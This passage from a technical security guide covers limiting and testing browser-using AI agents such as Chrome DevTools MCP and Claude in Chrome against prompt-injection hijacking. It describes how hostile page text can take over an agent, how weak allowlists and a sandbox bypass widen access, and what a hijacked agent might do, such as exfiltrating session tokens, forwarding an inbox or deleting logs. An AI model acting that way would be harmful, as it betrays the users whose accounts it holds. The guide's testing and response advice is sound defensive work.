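The script tool can act in all twelve accounts. Nine of them could contain the text that hijacks the agent, and seven could give the attacker access that continues after the browser closes. A script could still do harm in a service marked "no" in the last column, for example by changing the bank account that receives the developer's salary.

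Twelve is also a minimum, because two of the services are mailboxes, and the attacker may be able to use them to reset passwords at other services that the developer isn't logged in to.

Suppose the developer uses a test profile, logged in only to a test copy of the dashboard with a dummy account. The tool can then act only in that account. If the team wrote all the test data, it contains no text from outsiders. A script could still create an API key, but the key would only give access to the test copy.

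Arrangements between these two are common:

| Set-up | Accounts the script tool could reach |
|---|---|
| Everyday profile, any site | 12 real accounts |
| Everyday profile, with only the live dashboard allowed | 1 real account, or 12 if the allowlist fails |
| Separate profile, logged in to the live dashboard, any site | 1 real account, or 9 if the login went through the company's single sign-on |
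| Test profile, any site | 1 dummy account |

An allowlist and a separate profile can give the same count when the allowlist is correct, but a mistake in the allowlist exposes everything it was blocking. If the logins are removed first, such a mistake does less damage. The last row is no longer accurate if the dummy account's test server contains a copy of real customer data or can send real payments.

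### Matching the limits to the setting

For **local debugging**, the default separate profile and a dummy account are enough for most work, and the developer can leave the script tool on with little risk. If a fault depends on real data, the developer should use a separate profile with one real login, preferably with a restricted role, and an allowlist for that application. Auto-connect should be a last resort.

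On **shared test machines**, other people and programs may be able to reach the same browser. Each user or job needs its own data directory and its own copy of Chrome, since browser contexts don't provide that separation. Temporary profiles prevent one person's login from remaining for the next person. Administrators can also set a policy that prohibits remote debugging on machines where people keep their everyday profiles. Chromium's source code shows that the browser does not start remote debugging when this policy is set.

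**Unattended agents** need the tightest limits because nobody is there to answer a prompt or notice a banner. Auto-connect and 1Password's integration both rely on a person's approval, so neither suits an agent that works overnight. It should start in a disposable profile with no personal accounts and use tokens with narrow permissions that expire soon after the job is due to finish. Sensitive actions can wait in a queue until someone authenticates them.

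The operator should also enforce the site list on the network, because the browser tool's own allowlist may not work with every browser. In Classmethod's *I tried to use the Chrome DevTools MCP URL allowlist*, it didn't work with Kitesurf, a cloud browser from Cloudflare, because Kitesurf reported itself as Chrome 145. The agent worked again once the setting was removed, so a hurried operator might remove it. Classmethod warns that checking the visited addresses afterwards is too late to stop a leak.

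### Is a local agent any riskier than a terminal?

Some developers consider these precautions excessive for an agent on their own computer. *When your user is an AI agent* describes the risk as real but comparable to giving a program access to the terminal, where it can run commands as the user. Developers already accept a similar risk when they use `npm install`, which may run scripts from the software package it installs. A coding agent with terminal access could also open the file where Chrome stores its cookies.

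The argument is strong for an agent that can already run any command under the user's account. Such an agent could install software, change its own configuration or read files containing passwords. Ackerman and colleagues say that no software-only measure on any operating system can reliably prevent cookie theft once sophisticated malware is on the machine. Blocking the agent's browser tools but leaving its terminal unrestricted would therefore give limited protection.

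But the comparison considers only what the agent could do, not how likely an attacker is to control it. A software package usually comes from an identifiable publisher in a fixed version that other people can inspect, while a browser agent continually reads new text from strangers. If the agent also has a terminal, each page it opens is a possible source of commands for that terminal, so adding the browser makes the terminal access the developer had already granted riskier.

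The cookie file is also a weak example, because Google has spent several years making it harder for other programs to use Chrome's stored logins, including through changes in Chrome 136. Approving a browser connection lets the agent use logged-in sessions without defeating those protections. This includes device-bound sessions, whose keys a program can't copy.

Many coding agents also lack an unrestricted terminal, because their operators confine them to a project folder or block their network access. Google promotes auto-connect as a way to "bypass sandbox limitations". This is convenient for debugging, but it means the browser can give a confined agent access that its terminal lacks. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who uses a browser agent only to summarise email and never gave it a terminal.

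A developer who accepts the comparison should restrict both kinds of access together. Running the agent, its terminal and a test browser inside one virtual machine keeps all three away from the user's everyday browser profile and personal files.

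## Testing the limits and responding to an exposed token

An update can restore a tool that the operator removed, and a site filter can miss a pop-up window. An operator can find such gaps before an attacker does by testing the finished set-up as if someone had already hijacked the agent.

### A test that starts after the hijack

In this test, a simple script takes the model's place and requests every tool, site and action that the operator has forbidden. Everything else stays as it is in normal use, including the software that runs the tools and any permission rules. The test needs a separate browser profile with dummy accounts, because some of the forbidden requests may succeed.

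A script can easily test Google's DevTools package directly, because the package is a separate program that accepts requests in a published format. If the permission rules are in the coding agent instead, the script has to send its requests through the agent, because direct requests would bypass those rules. Some coding agents let the operator choose the address of the model's server, so the script can act as that server and send its requests to the agent.

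The script first gets the list of available tools and compares it with the approved list. It then requests each forbidden tool by name, since a tool missing from the first list may still run. Each test passes if ordinary code refuses the request and writes a log entry. The tester should also check the dummy account and a test server outside the allowlist, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened.

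Suppose a company has given an agent the trimmed tool set for the sign-up form, an allowlist containing only the staging site, and a rule that a person must approve deletions. An invented result sheet might look like this:

| Scripted request | Expected | What happened | Logged? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the sign-up page | Allowed | The page opened | Yes | Pass |
| Run a script in the page | Refused | Refused, no such tool | Yes | Pass |
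| List network requests | Refused | Refused, no such tool | No | Fail |
| Open the company's mail site | Refused | Refused, not on the allowlist | Yes | Pass |
| Open a pop-up that contacts the test server | Refused | The server received the request | No | Fail |
| Delete the dummy account | Held for approval | Held until the test ended | Yes | Pass |

The first row is a control. If the permitted page didn't open, the refusals below it might only mean that the browser had crashed. The network reader test counts as a failure even though the call was refused, because nobody would notice if a hijacked agent tried to use the tool. The pop-up failure is more serious, and the company would need to enforce its allowlist on the network as well.

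An operator can't easily replace the model in Claude in Chrome, whose tools are part of the extension. The next best test is to ask Claude, from a dummy account, to do each forbidden action. If Claude itself declines, the result is inconclusive, because a hijacked model might comply. Evidence that code blocked the action is better, such as the policy banner that Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* describes for blocked pages in the desktop app's built-in browser.

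Injection tests, such as those behind Anthropic's published success rates, measure how often an attacker gains control. They need many attempts, and the results change with the model and the attacks. The scripted test measures what an attacker could do after gaining control. One successful forbidden request shows that a limit has failed, and a different model shouldn't change the result. Google recommends confirming that safeguards prevent unauthorised actions and data theft without limiting the agent unnecessarily, so the operator should also run the agent's usual tasks.

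An agent can pass every test of its limits and still be unsafe. For example, an agent that is allowed to read and send email could forward the whole inbox without making a forbidden request. Whoever approves the agent still has to decide whether its permitted actions would be acceptable if an attacker controlled it.

### Planting fake tokens

To learn where secrets go during permitted work, which the scripted test doesn't show, the operator can plant fake tokens in a test page and search for them afterwards. Each location needs a different token so that a match identifies the source. A reasonable set would include tokens in a request's address, a header, a response body and a console message.

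The fake tokens should have the same length and format as the service's real ones, because some redaction software uses these features to recognise secrets. At least one should also be planted where it would be hard to detect. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an audit of agent logs that found an exposed key in a list of running programs printed by a debugging command. The key was in the middle of a longer command, so a filter looking for a simple label followed by a value could have missed it. The researchers then tested their own redaction method with 852 planted values in 200 sessions.

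The operator then runs the agent's usual tasks, followed by a script that calls every permitted reading tool at its most detailed setting. The usual tasks show what the agent normally picks up, and the script shows how much an attacker could collect. The search should cover:

- transcripts, including the inputs to tool calls as well as the model's replies
- tool logs and any files the tools saved
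- outgoing traffic, which the test machine has to route through a proxy that can decrypt it

Tool inputs are easy to overlook. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a defence that puts fake credentials in an agent's context and uses text matching as a backup, but it doesn't cover credentials passed in structured tool calls, such as when a browser agent types a token into a form.

A search for the exact token can also miss a copy that the agent has encoded or shortened, so the operator should also search for common encodings of the token and for its first dozen or so characters. Text searches don't work on screenshots, which someone has to check by eye or with text-recognition software.

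A fake token that raises an alarm when used is a useful addition. Canarytokens, a widely used product, sends a network alert when someone triggers a planted item. According to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), such alarms fail when the stolen material passes through a service that strips active content, as is typical when a language model reads a file. The alarm also would not go off if the agent read the token but nobody used it, though a search of the transcript would find the token.

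If a token appears only in the transcript, a tool has exposed it. If it appears in traffic to an outside server other than the model provider's, it has leaked. In either case, the operator should find out which tool returned the token and either remove that tool or make it return less detail.

Console messages deserve particular attention because a browser's console reader puts them into the model's context, much as the software around a model does with whatever a program prints. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) found 1,708 security issues in 520 of the add-on skills that people install in agents. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities because the printed output reached the model's context.

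### What to log, and what to leave out

The log needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct a hijacked session. For each tool call, it could record the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time, user and session | 14:02:07, test user 3, session 381 |
| Set-up | Model, tool version and approval mode |
| Tool and inputs | Open page, `app.example.com/callback`, query string removed |
| Decision | Allowed by the site list, with no person asked |
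| Result | Page loaded, 48 kB returned, one secret removed |

For a page-script tool, the log should include the script with any secrets removed, because the operator can tell almost nothing about what the tool did from its name. Requests the script sends won't appear as separate tool calls, so the operator also needs a record of network traffic.

Borah recommends logging every tool call, prompt and returned payload, and warns that without a record of normal behaviour "a hijacked agent looks healthy". Complete payloads would help an investigator, but the log would then contain tokens, as the support files in the Okta breach did. More people may have access to the log than to the original accounts, and backups may keep it long after the browser has closed.

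Logging code should remove secrets before it writes each log entry, since a later clean-up may not reach the backups. It can replace each token with a fingerprint, a short string computed from the token and a secret key. An investigator can then see that the same token appeared in two places, but can't use the fingerprint to log in. Testers can check whether the redaction works by searching the log for the planted tokens.

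The log should be on a machine the agent can't change, because a hijacked agent with terminal access might delete the evidence. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, requires tamper-resistant logs from systems that issue and check tokens, for much the same reason. It also lists logs among the places tokens leak from.

### Repeating the tests after updates

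Claude in Chrome shows how quickly a result sheet can go out of date. Anthropic announced automatic approval with the general release on 26 August 2026, and it has now replaced user approval as the default in the newer side panel. Anthropic says that if users choose another mode, it stays in effect for later sessions.

According to Anthropic, Enterprise plans keep the older panel until an administrator enables Cowork in the cloud. An administrator who enables it for an unrelated reason may also change how the browser agent gets approval.

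Access to financial sites has changed too, but the date is unclear. The extension blocked them in the pilot that began in August 2025, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Anthropic's current safety guide, which cites tests of a model released on 28 May 2026, says that Claude asks for permission before accessing them, so a permission prompt has apparently replaced a block enforced in code. Yet Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still lists banking and investment sites among the categories blocked by default, and Borah described them as blocked in September. An operator can check whether they are still blocked by asking Claude to open a bank's public home page in a profile with no logins.

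Neither change appears in Anthropic's *Release notes*, which cover the company's apps up to November 2026, so someone who relied on them to decide when to retest would have missed both. Chrome also normally updates extensions automatically, and a provider can change a model or classifier on its own servers without updating the extension.

The full test should therefore run after any known change to the browser, tools, model or organisation's settings, and also on a schedule. Between full tests, a daily script can compare the current tool list with the approved one and alert someone if they differ. Google similarly advises developers to evaluate their agents routinely because both agents and attacks keep changing.

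### Responding to an exposed token

The first sign of trouble is often a real token in a transcript, with no evidence that anyone has stolen it. The operator should still revoke it, because that usually only means logging in again. If there are also signs of a hijack, the response has four steps.

Official guidance covers most of them. *Block and Reissue Tokens* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes what to do about a stolen token. It is part of a database of countermeasures that CISA released in July 2025, according to the agency's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025). Microsoft's *Token theft playbook* gives more detailed instructions for organisations that use its login services.

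A hijacked browser agent can send out a token when neither the user's machine nor a server contains malware, so a clean virus scan doesn't rule out an attack. In its guidance, CISA tells investigators that anyone able to steal tokens has compromised one or the other, but that assumption doesn't fit browser agents. Investigators should also look for the page or email the agent was reading when its behaviour changed.

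#### Stop the agent

Anthropic advises users to stop a task immediately if Claude opens unexpected sites, raises unrelated topics or requests sensitive information. Closing the laptop may not stop the task because, according to Anthropic, Cowork sessions have been able to run on its servers since 7 July 2026, even while the user's computer is off. Without Chrome, the agent should lose access to the user's tabs, but it might still be able to act through connected services such as the Microsoft 365 connector, which can send email if administrators have allowed it.

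The user should stop the task in the Claude account itself, turn off any scheduled tasks and then close the browser. With other products, the user should end the agent's process and its debugging connection. Someone should then save the transcript and logs in a restricted folder, because they record which credentials the agent read.

Microsoft notes that gathering information about attackers is sometimes more important than responding immediately, although its own example puts containment first. Containment is the better choice here because the attacker in the BeyondTrust incident was using a stolen cookie within half an hour.

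#### End sessions and revoke tokens

This step is best done from a different device or a clean browser profile. If the agent could read email, the mailbox is the first account to secure, because an attacker can use it to reset other passwords. For each affected account, CISA advises revoking the tokens, forcing a password reset and considering whether to disable the account.

Some tokens keep working after the operator tries to revoke them. A site that keeps a record of each session can delete the record, which makes the session cookie useless. Other services accept any token with a valid signature without checking a central record, so the token may work until it expires. NIST says immediate revocation is not always possible in such systems and generally recommends lifetimes of no more than an hour. In Microsoft 365, administrators can revoke refresh tokens but not access tokens, which last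 an hour by default, according to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025).

For a company's Google accounts, Google says that resetting a user's sign-in cookies doesn't sign the user out of apps such as Drive for desktop. Suspending the user resets both the cookies and the OAuth tokens, according to Google's *Identify and secure compromised accounts*, so it is the safer first step.

On the invented accounting site described earlier, the operator would start by revoking the longest-lived credentials, the refresh token and the single sign-on cookie. The signed PDF link would probably expire before anyone got to it. An operator can rehearse this with a dummy account by revoking its tokens, trying them every few minutes and noting when each one stops working.

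#### Look for lasting changes

An attacker may have created access that doesn't depend on the stolen token. Microsoft's playbook tells investigators to look for new inbox rules, login methods and devices, and to remove added login methods before re-enabling an account. After a browser hijack, the search should also cover:

- file shares and public links
- newly authorised apps and API keys
- guests or collaborators added to chats and code repositories
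- changed recovery addresses and payment details

The agent's own settings need checking too. Claude in Chrome keeps a permission history and a list of sites the user has set to always allow. Since August 2026, Cowork has also had a memory that users can view and edit. An attacker's text could conceivably have left a false entry in that memory, as Zenity planted entries in browser histories.

Microsoft also recommends searching any data the attacker accessed for more credentials and replacing those too. A stolen mailbox may contain passwords that colleagues sent by email. If the operator finds a login method or app that the attacker added, they should remove it and then end all sessions again, because the attacker may have used it to start a new one.

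#### Delete or restrict the transcripts

Deleting a transcript doesn't disable a token that someone has already copied, and deleting it too early would destroy the record of which credentials to revoke. Once the tokens no longer work and the investigation is over, the operator can delete the copies nobody needs. If the organisation has to keep a transcript as evidence, it should remove the secrets from the working copy and limit access to the original.

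The token may exist in more places than the user expects. Side-panel sessions, including screenshots of the tabs Claude worked in, are saved to the user's history and can be opened on other devices. Anthropic can also keep the latest screenshot in its record of an automatic safety check, and deleting the local files would not remove that copy. Other copies may be in tool logs, saved network recordings, backups and support tickets. Searching for the token's fingerprint can find redacted log entries, but finding unredacted copies requires searching for the token itself, preferably with a tool that doesn't record search terms.
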